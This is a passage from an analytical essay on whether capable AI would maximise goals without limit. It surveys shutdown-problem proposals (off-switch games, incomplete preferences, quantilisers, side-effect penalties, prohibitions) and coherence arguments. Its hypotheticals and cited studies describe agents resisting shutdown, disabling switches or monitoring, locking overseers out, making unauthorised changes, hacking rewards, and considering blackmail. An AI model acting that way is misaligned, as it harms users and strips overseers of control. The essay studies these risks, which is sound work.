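The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Suppose it scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The adjusted payoff for shutdown is then also 10, so the agent values the plan at 10, although heads is no more likely than before. On a larger scale, the agent would have a reason to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they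 failed.

### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues suspected that a solution might have to abandon maximisation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps maximisation but makes the agent unsure of its objective. The agent is a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, though it doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

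Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because they stop the robot whenever the action would do harm. The robot would therefore lose 4 points by disabling the switch.

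If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 0.1, deferring is worth 5. At 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and at higher error rates the robot does better to ignore the person. Ignoring a person isn't always sinister. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

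The original analysis of the off-switch game assumes a milder form of human error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting at once gives it 10, while deferring gives it 10 − 10e, where e is the person's chance of making a mistake. The robot therefore gains nothing by deferring, and it loses if e is above zero. If the robot is only partly sure, and the possible gain and loss are the same size, it prefers deferring only when it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure would act without deferring to anyone who errs more than 1 per cent of the time.

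Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as they like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. The robot must also treat the person's decision as informative. If it regarded a press of the switch as random, it would have no reason to defer.

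### Whether the uncertainty runs out

As the robot learns more about what the person wants, it becomes less likely to be wrong and has less reason to defer. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, explains that instead of letting people switch it off, an uncertain agent would do better to keep running, learn the rest of what it needs to know, and then act. In the example above, finding out for itself whether the action is good would be worth 6 to the robot, as much as deferring to a perfect overseer and more than deferring to a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn this only from the person's use of the switch, and that other sources of information could change the result.

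This would matter little if the agent were learning what people really wanted, because an agent that knew this would rarely need stopping. But the post imagines an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so once it has learned that, it will treat nothing people do as a correction. *Corrigibility* gives a similar example of an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent would be keen to learn whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

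Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, answered this objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that the post reproduces. He maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. He said it would start from weak assumptions about what people want and converge on an answer gradually as evidence came in. He also rejected the complaint that designers have only replaced the problem of specifying human values with the problem of specifying how to learn them. He considered this real progress, because a person who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write down a method for calculating it. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule could be much simpler than the values themselves, but replied that if the rule were wrong, the AI would learn the wrong goal and still not let anyone switch it off.

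Russell's reply works as long as the agent gives some probability to what people really want and interprets their behaviour sensibly. It will then treat alarmed people reaching for the switch as strong evidence against whatever it is doing. The reply fails if the designers have left what people really want out of the possibilities the agent considers, because no amount of evidence can then lead the agent to it. The agent's uncertainty therefore doesn't protect people if its way of learning their wishes is faulty.

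The post also reports the practical objection that nobody knows how to give an AI this kind of uncertainty. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, which include today's leading models.

### Incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. Someone may have no preference between working as a nurse and working as a violin maker, and still have none if nursing paid an extra £10 a year. If that person had valued the two jobs exactly equally, the extra £10 would have made them prefer nursing. Preferences with gaps like this are called *incomplete*.

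*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a blog post, shows why such gaps might be necessary. People want an agent to work for good results while it is running, but to use no resources to make shutdown more or less likely. If the agent ranked every outcome and was indifferent between shutdown and a good result, and between shutdown and a poor result, it would also have to be indifferent between the good and poor results. It would then have no reason to work.

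In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley therefore suggests training agents to have no preference between any two runs of different lengths, where a run lasts until the agent shuts down. During training, the agent gets less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent can still prefer one run to another of the same length, so it can pursue a goal. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips faces this choice.

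| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Chance that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Resist shutdown | 9 | 19 | 0.9 | 18 |

A maximiser would resist, because that gives it more paperclips on average. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. The proposal is attractive because it works even though the agent has a bad goal. It does require that resisting leave the agent worse off, which Thornley expects to be true in practice because resisting uses up time, energy or computing power. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in this way in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long runs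 and to perform nearly as well as possible within each.

The main criticism is that incomplete preferences tend to complete themselves, a process called "trammelling" in the blog post. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that people will press an agent's shutdown button, a 30 per cent chance that they won't and the result will be poor, and a 20 per cent chance that they won't and the result will be good. The agent might cause a press in a third of the cases that would have gone poorly, and prevent a press in equally many cases where people would have pressed the button, which then go well. The chance of a press is still 50 per cent, but the chance of a good result has risen from 20 to 30 per cent. The agent's preferences favour this because the net effect is only to replace poor results with good ones. But the button was meant to let people decide when to shut the agent down, and they no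 longer do.

Thornley replies in the comments that trammelling can fill a gap in an agent's preferences but can't reverse a preference it already has. His agent already prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it, as in the table, so filling the gaps won't make it resist. John Wentworth and David Lorell have also argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into strategies that are worse by the agents' own standards. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to show that they need not. Thornley's reply is convincing where resistance makes the agent worse off at every length. It doesn't cover cases where resisting doesn't make the agent worse off, or where it would improve the agent's results at some length. Grid worlds also don't show that training would give a far more capable system the same preferences.

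Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent extends the game. Thornley's agent chooses between the two lengths at random, and would do so even if the longer game offered a million coins. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown. If an assistant would have stopped when asked anyway, the proposal makes it less useful without any benefit. But an agent with a badly wrong goal does less damage if it isn't trying to keep itself running.

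## Whether limiting the goal removes the danger

Limiting an agent's goal may not remove the danger, because the agent can always become a little more certain that it has succeeded. Bostrom illustrated this with an agent whose goal is only 32 paperclips, and repeated the argument in *Superintelligence* with a million. As the philosopher John Danaher recounts in an essay for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, the agent in the book goes on making paperclips after the millionth and may build a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it could have failed.

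### The price of one more check

Suppose the agent is again 99.9 per cent sure of success after its first count, and that each recount, with any necessary repairs, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Further count | Probability of success afterwards | Gain in expected score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| Second | 99.999% | 0.00009 |
| Third | 99.9999% | 0.000009 |

The gain from each further count shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If each count subtracts 0.0001 points from the agent's score, only the first further count is worth making. The agent then stops at 99.99 per cent, and its owners lose about one success in ten thousand.

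A tiny penalty on effort is therefore enough to stop the checking, provided it covers everything the plan uses. If it covered only the agent's own electricity, the agent could avoid it by getting other machines to count. The penalty also does little about step 4. In the earlier example, ruling out an interruption was worth 0.09 to the agent, which is 900 times the penalty for a count, so the agent would still resist interruption if resisting took little effort.

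### Deadlines and targets

A deadline also removes the reason to keep checking. If the goal is a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can change its score, so it has no reason to spend years building up resources. "As soon as possible" is not a deadline, because the agent could deliver the paperclips and then check them forever. But even with a deadline, the agent can still do harm before midnight, and harm that appears later doesn't affect its score. For example, it might run the machines so hard that they break down soon after midnight. Deadlines also prevent developers from using the agent for long projects, unless they divide the projects into short tasks and leave the long-range planning to someone else.

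Another option is a target that the agent can overshoot, such as keeping a greenhouse at 20 degrees, where the score falls if the temperature is too high or too low. Researchers have begun testing whether language models can keep to such targets. These targets remove the reason to produce more and more, but not the reason to seek control. Gardeners who open the door let the cold in, so the agent would score higher if it locked them out. Such targets also suit only goals where more isn't better, since an agent with a target of treating 10,000 patients has no reason to treat another.

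### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Bostrom's agent has a limited goal but still looks for the plan most likely to achieve it. A *satisficer* instead accepts any plan that clears a threshold, such as a 95 per cent chance of success. Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that nothing guarantees a satisficer will choose a plan that people would find natural.

Suppose a thousand plans meet the threshold, of which 990 involve running a factory normally and ten involve seizing a power station. A satisficer is indifferent among them, so its rule gives it no reason to avoid the ten. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its safety depends on the search order. A search that begins with routine plans will probably end with one. The threshold also matters, because if normal production succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, a 95 per cent threshold rules out every routine plan and leaves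 only plans like seizing the power station.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) mentions the further objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to clear a threshold. A satisficer is also less useful, because one that accepts a 95 per cent chance of success has no reason to prefer a plan that would succeed 99 per cent of the time, even if both take the same effort.

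*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a milder version for language models. As a model writes its answer, the method chooses words that maximise a main score while meeting preset thresholds on other measures of quality. The thresholds limit what the model may sacrifice, but it is not a satisficer because the main score is still maximised.

### Choosing from the best ordinary actions

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* to deal with the satisficer's indifference. It starts from a base distribution, for example the probability that a person would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser. Marklund and colleagues' theorem that moderate optimisation can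 beat no optimisation gives some reason to look for a value of q in between.

Keeping a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its level under the original distribution. This bound holds for any kind of harm, so designers don't have to list the harms in advance, as they would with a penalty or a prohibition.

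However, this guarantee weakens as the agent takes more actions. If q is 0.01 and an ordinary action has an expected harm of one in a million, on a scale where 1 is a catastrophe, the limit on expected harm is one in ten thousand per action. After 10,000 actions the limit on the total reaches 1, so it provides almost no protection. An agent that took 1,000 actions a day would reach that point in ten days.

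Even that sum assumes that each action causes harm separately. Suppose harm occurs only when two actions in a row both come from the top 1 per cent. A person choosing independently would do this once in 10,000 pairs, but the quantiliser would do it every time, so the multiplier is 10,000 instead of 100. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions that unfold over many steps and gives an efficient algorithm. Quantilising a whole course of action as a single choice keeps the multiplier at 1/q, but the agent can then improve only slightly on ordinary behaviour at each step, on average.

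The same arithmetic also limits the benefits. If a researcher has a one in a million chance of finding a cure, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten thousand chance. Making the cure likely would take a q of around one in a million, which would raise the limit on expected harm to 1. Quantilisers are therefore suited to doing ordinary work unusually well, but poorly suited to the unprecedented achievements people hope for from superintelligence.

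Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation in three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being further right, so the maximiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points for ever. Quantilisers trained on human play beat the maximisers in all three tasks.

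Quantilisers did less well against plain imitation. The strictest one was much better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse at the other two tasks. Carey also proves that the guarantee depends on the direction of the proxy's error. It is useful when there is a limit to how far the proxy can underestimate an action. Without that limit, the agent may discard ordinary actions that were much better than the proxy indicated, and imitation offers the better guarantee.

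Developers of language models already use a method closely related to the quantiliser, often called best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-100 can make any given answer at most 100 times as likely as it would be without selection, much like a quantiliser with q = 0.01. The chosen answer may still have scored highest because the reward model made a mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by judging answers more pessimistically where the reward model may be unreliable.

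### Penalties for side effects

Another approach keeps the goal and penalises changes to everything else. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent that would walk round a vase but still break eggs to make an omelette. They subtracted β × d from the agent's reward, where d measures its effect on the world and β sets the strength of the penalty. The agent goes round the vase because the detour reduces its reward by less than the penalty for breaking the vase would, but it still breaks the eggs because the reward for making an omelette exceeds the penalty.

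Their measure, *relative reachability*, compares the world after the agent acts with a baseline, such as the world if the agent had done nothing. It calculates how much harder each possible state has become to reach, counting improvements as zero, and d is the average across all states. Suppose a world has ten states, and an agent has to move a box to get past. Pushing the box into a corner makes six states permanently unreachable, so d is 0.6. Pushing it aside makes only one unreachable, so d is 0.1, but this takes two extra steps, and the agent loses a point for each. With β = 10, the agent loses 6 points by pushing the box into the corner and 1 + 2 = 3 by pushing it aside, so it pushes the box aside. With β = 3, the losses are 1.8 and 2.3, so it pushes the box into the corner.

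Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Designers of a real system would have no such measure. The tests, run in tiny simulated grid worlds, did show how a badly designed penalty can itself cause bad behaviour.

| Test | Desired behaviour | A penalty that failed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Reach a goal without disturbing a diner's food | Relative reachability compared with the starting state | Took the sushi off the conveyor belt |
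| Vase | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt | Most penalties compared with never having acted | Collected its reward, then put the vase back |
| Box | Push the box aside | A check on whether the baseline state was still reachable | Pushed it into the corner |
| Off switch | Leave the switch alone | Relative reachability compared with never having acted | Disabled the switch |

In the sushi test, a diner eating the food is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent prevented it. In the vase test, the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so leaving it intact kept adding to the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment fixes both problems. Relative reachability passed the first three tests with this "stepwise" baseline.

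The off-switch failure has a different cause. If the agent did nothing, it was shut down and could then reach no states at all. Disabling the switch therefore counted as an improvement, and the penalty did not apply to improvements.

*Attainable utility preservation*, described in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that raises or lowers its ability to pursue them. Acquiring power greatly changes that ability, so the penalty is directly relevant to step 3. The extra goals can even be random. Five were enough to prevent a side effect that none of them was about, which suggests that breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once.

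The version that learned by trial and error still failed the off-switch test because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. With a single extra goal of staying on, the penalty would be 1 when it should have been about 250. Comparing the results several steps ahead corrects this in principle. The penalty can also be too strong. Reaching the goal ended each test and left the agent unable to pursue anything else, so an agent with a penalty weight above 1 never finished its task.

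Penalties for side effects discourage large changes, including good ones. A cure for cancer would alter what people and machines could do for decades. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for measuring side effects in some jobs. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent driving on a winding road stopped acting, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. The exact version of relative reachability, one of these penalties, also requires comparing every pair of states, which means about 10,000 comparisons even in a world of 100 states.

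### Side effects in language-model agents

Nobody can list all the states of an office computer system, so work on language-model agents relies on cruder tests. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and strengthens the penalty after failures. Other methods block actions from outside the agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one guard that gives each action only the permissions it needs and another that stops actions that are hard to reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by reversibility. Such guards are practical, but as outside constraints they work only while the agent can't get around them.

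*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents cause side effects in ordinary work. It gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with a list of permitted changes. In 15.2 per cent of runs the agent did something unauthorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked it to cancel one. Much of this came from vague requests, where agents often guessed even though they had been told to ask. On clear requests, 4.1 per cent of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The test doesn't measure how much harm the unauthorised changes do, and most of them look like ordinary carelessness.

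In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the box test. All four did worse on the hidden safety measure than on the visible score. GPT-5-mini, for example, got 34.8 on the hidden measure and 41.2 on the visible score, out of about 45 on each. The instructions didn't mention side effects, so the results are evidence that the models lacked caution by default, but little evidence of how they would respond to a penalty.

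### Absolute prohibitions

Designers could instead forbid an AI from certain acts, whatever the benefit. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that this is a sensible safeguard even for people who reject absolute rules in ethics. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely to be misaligned than right, so a rule against such acts would rarely block a correct decision.

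Absolute rules are hard to apply to risky acts. Forbidding every risk of killing someone would rule out driving to the supermarket, and forbidding only acts that are certain to kill would allow a 99 per cent risk of death. Barrington proposes that the agent calculate how badly it expects each act to break the rule, round the result, and use ordinary benefits to choose among acts that round to the same figure. Suppose it rounds to the nearest 0.1 expected deaths. A one in a million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so the agent may drive. A one in a million chance of killing a billion people comes to 1,000 expected deaths, and no benefit would make the agent prefer it to a safe alternative.

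Rounding also eases the problem that an agent with an absolute priority might work for ever on tiny improvements in its chance of obeying, but it doesn't remove that problem for the worst outcomes. If an act could kill eight billion people, raising the probability of that by one in ten billion adds 0.8 expected deaths, which is too much to round away. Barrington lets the size of the rounding vary with the situation, so designers would have to allow for such cases. They would also have to stop an agent from splitting one forbidden risk into many permitted ones, which Barrington suggests doing by rounding more finely as the risks add up.

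Loopholes are a harder problem. Barrington's own example is an AI that is forbidden to kill people and so makes them miserable enough to kill themselves. In one proposed design, a maximiser suggests actions and a separate system vetoes the unacceptable ones. Barrington argues that the maximiser would learn to stop valuing acts it expects the other system to veto. But it could equally learn which harmful acts the other system fails to recognise, and with enough optimisation pressure it would seek them out. Prohibitions are therefore most useful where the forbidden act is easy to define and hardly ever right, though they still rule out the act in the rare cases where breaking the rule would be better.

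### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent with its own goals. He proposes instead a collection of AI services that each do a bounded job, such as translating documents or designing circuits, and none would need a goal that extends beyond its task. This limits what each system does as well as how hard it optimises. Thornley's idea of incomplete preferences could serve as a second safeguard for any service that had to act over time.

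The drawback of Drexler's approach is that people have to connect the services themselves. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Drexler's report from the blog Slate Star Codex, services could help with each part of AI research while human researchers still put the results to use. That takes time and labour, and many developers have chosen to avoid it. The agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, for example, could all use email, calendars and tickets together. The paper's results give Drexler's approach some support, because agents made unauthorised changes in 21.0 per cent of runs where the relevant information was spread across several tools, compared with 9.4 per cent where the task stood on its own. The two groups of tasks also differed in other ways, so combining tools may not explain the whole gap.

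### Whether competition would remove the limits

Defenders of the argument can reply that limits won't last, because a company that drops them will have a more useful product than its rivals. The strength of this reply depends on the limit. Customers want penalties on effort and deadlines anyway, since they don't want to pay for needless rechecking. They also dislike agents that make changes they didn't ask for, such as cancelling the wrong meeting. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 completed 88.1 per cent of tasks and DeepSeek V3.2 completed 87.6 per cent, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent. At this level of ability, agents seem able to avoid side effects without losing much usefulness.

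The reply is much stronger against quantilisers, strict penalties on gaining power, and services that need people to connect them. These limits sacrifice the most performance where success is most rewarding, as in finding a new drug or running a company better than any human could. A developer behind its rivals would be tempted to relax them. Even so, competition favours systems that do more of what customers will pay for, which is less extreme than pursuing a goal with no limit on resources. A company also has its own reasons to stop an agent that uses the company's whole computing budget on one order.

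The argument would still apply if only one developer built a system without limits. According to *Book Review*, Drexler expects somebody to build a self-improving general agent eventually and agrees that it could go very badly. He hopes that powerful AI services will already exist by then and will help people defend themselves against it. If so, limiting most systems would still be worthwhile, because it would give people safer tools to use against the unlimited one.

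## Whether advanced AI would maximise anything at all

Step 5 of the argument is that an AI would pursue its goal without limit unless the goal itself had limits. If this is false, such limits don't matter. Defenders believe step 5 for two main reasons. The first comes from decision theory and implies that any sufficiently capable agent would behave like a maximiser, however its makers built it. The second is that developers will train AI systems to be relentless because relentless systems are useful.

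### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose an AI agent that buys computers for a company prefers server A to server B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay £10 to swap any server for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a dealer offers it three swaps.

| Swap | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and £10 | C | £10 |
| 2 | C and £10 | B | £20 |
| 3 | B and £10 | A | £30 |

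The agent preferred what it received each time, but it now has the server it started with and £30 less. A hundred rounds of this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, would cost it £3,000.

An agent that looked ahead could escape this pump by turning down the second swap, because it could see that taking B would lead it back to A, which it likes less than C. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a stricter test in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where the agent must lose needlessly even though it knows the whole sequence of offers beforehand.

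The coherence argument combines such losses with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. An agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility (its expected score, in the terms used so far) if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or values them exactly equally.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
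- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble that was close enough to a certain A, but not for one that was close enough to a certain C.

Defenders then argue that an agent that breaks these conditions is open to sure losses, and that a highly capable agent would not leave itself open to them and must therefore be a maximiser. If this argument worked, step 5 would follow from capability alone.

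Thornley, whose shutdown proposal relies on incomplete preferences, objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents are exposed to sure losses unless they maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The theorems about "Dutch books", sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about needlessly bad strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

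### Avoiding losses without maximising

Thornley's main example is about completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. She might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing.

She can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone. The rule never makes her act against her preferences, because she has no preference between the album and the egg. Thornley shows that the rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers.

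A defender could reply that the rule gradually completes her preferences, since she now acts as if the album were better than the bare egg. This resembles the trammelling problem for Thornley's shutdown proposal. But how the gaps in her preferences are filled depends on which offers she happens to receive, and she may never receive enough offers to fill them all.

It is also hard to defend continuity by arguing that agents who violate it lose out. An agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a nuclear war, however small. This violates continuity, and people may think it foolish when the chance is one in a trillion, but the agent gets a slightly safer world for its penny. A designer who gave a safety rule absolute priority would be building an agent that violates continuity in the same way.

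Even circular preferences can survive in a competitive world. Suppose a company's three directors rank projects X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies often vote like this without anyone draining their bank accounts, because an exploiter would have to know the directors' rankings and be able to offer the right trades. Fraud, threats and inside information are much easier ways to take advantage of someone, and consistent preferences don't protect against them. A developer might therefore do better to train an agent to recognise fraud than to remove every last inconsistency from its preferences.

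### Any behaviour maximises something

A deeper problem with the coherence argument, as Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, is that any behaviour can count as maximising some utility function. Every agent perfectly maximises a function that gives it one point for doing what it was going to do anyway and zero for anything else. A robot that spins on the spot until its battery dies is an ideal maximiser by this standard. So is the purchasing agent, if it values making those three swaps in that order.

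Knowing that an agent maximises something is therefore not enough to predict whether it will seek power or resist shutdown. Those predictions require a goal about results in the world, such as the number of paperclips. Shah rejects only the inference that an agent will have such a goal because it is intelligent, and treats whether people will build goal-directed systems as a separate question.

The AI researcher Katja Grace replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the arguments still show a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. This weaker claim is plausible. Developers usually score a system on its results, so one that wasted money on circular trades would score badly, and training would tend to correct it. But then the case for step 5 depends on what training does to a system, and very little on the theorem.

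### Trained by reward or seeking reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should not assume the resulting system wants reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training could produce a robot that aims to get rubbish into bins, or one that aims to get the button pressed. Both would behave identically during training and earn the same reward, so the reward can't select for one over the other. Their behaviour would differ only if the robot got the chance to press the button itself. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over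 doing the task without getting the reward.

Turner expects the robot to care mainly about rubbish. Its successful actions came from recognising rubbish and moving it, so the reward strengthened those habits. A robot that understood the button that triggers its reward might even avoid pressing it, since doing so would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish where it was. He compares this with evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that care about doing so.

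Some learning methods are mathematically guaranteed to end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these guarantees require the learner to explore in ways no real system could, since an AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. He limits his claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning ahead through a model of the world, and does not analyse what happens when training starts from a language model. He also thinks capable systems may come to care about reward to some degree, but not primarily.

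If Turner is right, the theorems about incomplete proxies apply less directly than they seem to. Developers who rewarded a land manager for crops might not get a crop maximiser, but they might get a system that pursues something else just as hard. Turner's robot stops training from removing its concern for rubbish, as step 4 predicts. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope says in a footnote to the essay that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values.

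MIRI starts from a similar premise but reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Training searches for parameters that score well, and it may find a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a different objective. Drawing on work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, MIRI separates outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal to train for, from inner alignment, which means getting that goal into the system. It considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. In its view, developers can't reliably make an AI pursue any particular goal, so they are not yet able to cause a disaster by choosing the wrong one. The system would instead pursue a goal that is related to the training goal but unpredictable, much as people crave sweet and fatty food that no longer keeps them healthy.

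Turner and MIRI therefore disagree about what the system's goal would be, if not reward. Turner expects a goal close to the task and hopes that developers can learn to shape it. MIRI expects the goal to diverge from the task as the system becomes more capable. Neither expectation follows from how reinforcement learning works, and neither requires the system to have one goal that outweighs everything else.

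### Language models and stable goals

A language model in ordinary use has fixed parameters. It produces likely continuations of a text and receives no reward. This is a good reason not to call it a reward maximiser, but it doesn't rule out that the model pursues goals. The chess program Stockfish doesn't change its parameters during a game either, and it still searches for winning moves.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that agents built from language models can keep a stable goal. The underlying model has no access to earlier exchanges unless someone puts them back into its input. It may answer the same question differently each time, and small changes in wording can alter its behaviour. Including the history of a task in the input makes the model more consistent, but that history is only more text, which someone can shorten or reorder.

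Such instability would make it hard to carry out a plan lasting years. However, the software around a model can repeat the goal at every step, so an agent may be more persistent than the model it runs on. Randomness is also a poor safeguard when companies run agents in large numbers. If an agent disabled its monitoring in one run out of 10,000, and a company ran it 100,000 times a day, it would disable its monitoring ten times a day on average. These failures would pose a lasting danger only if they could build on one another, or if a single run could do enough damage.

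### Too many possibilities to compute

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that a real maximiser is physically impossible. A chess player has about 30 possible moves each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could compare them all, even one built from every particle in the universe, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess or a short essay.

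Heylighen applies the same reasoning to instrumental convergence. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, floods, software bugs and meteorites as well as people. It would also have to work out how its remedies affected each other. Replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but bring rust, and replacing the metal with concrete would bring concrete rot. He concludes that no agent could finish this job, however intelligent.

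In Heylighen's account, real intelligence avoids the problem by considering only what is relevant, and values determine what is relevant. Animals inherited their values from evolution as many separate responses, such as pain, thirst and disgust, that are not combined into a single score. Language models absorbed theirs from human writing. A model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory looks for plausible next steps, which do not include using human flesh as a raw material. Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models because they absorbed values along with the knowledge that makes them capable.

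The impossibility result is correct but proves less than Heylighen wants. Stockfish beats every human at chess without searching every possible sequence of moves. Finding a very good plan can be easy even when finding the best one is impossible. An agent that picks 459 plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score has a 99 per cent chance of finding a plan in the top 1 per cent, whether there are a million possible plans or 10²⁰⁰⁰. For the same chance of finding one in the top millionth, it needs about 4.6 million tries. Likewise, an agent doesn't have to remove every obstacle to be dangerous, since it could ignore the termites and still stop an engineer who is about to switch it off.

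Heylighen's argument about guidance is stronger. If only one plan in 10³⁰ would allow an AI to overpower humanity, random guessing would never find it, so the AI would need good judgement about where to look. A language model learns much of that judgement from people, along with their sense of what is unthinkable. The danger then depends on whether further training can weaken that restraint while preserving the judgement.

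Heylighen accepts that AI systems exploit loopholes in their rewards, and that they are more likely to do so the harder developers push them to maximise one measure. He also accepts that an AI trying to save a user's job might look for damaging information with which to blackmail the user's boss, and he suggests guardrails to prevent this. If an AI needs such guardrails, becoming capable has not been enough to give it decent values. Heylighen adds that AI has no evolved drive to survive or dominate, but as Carlsmith argued, power is useful to an agent whether or not the agent evolved.

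### How close to a maximiser is close enough

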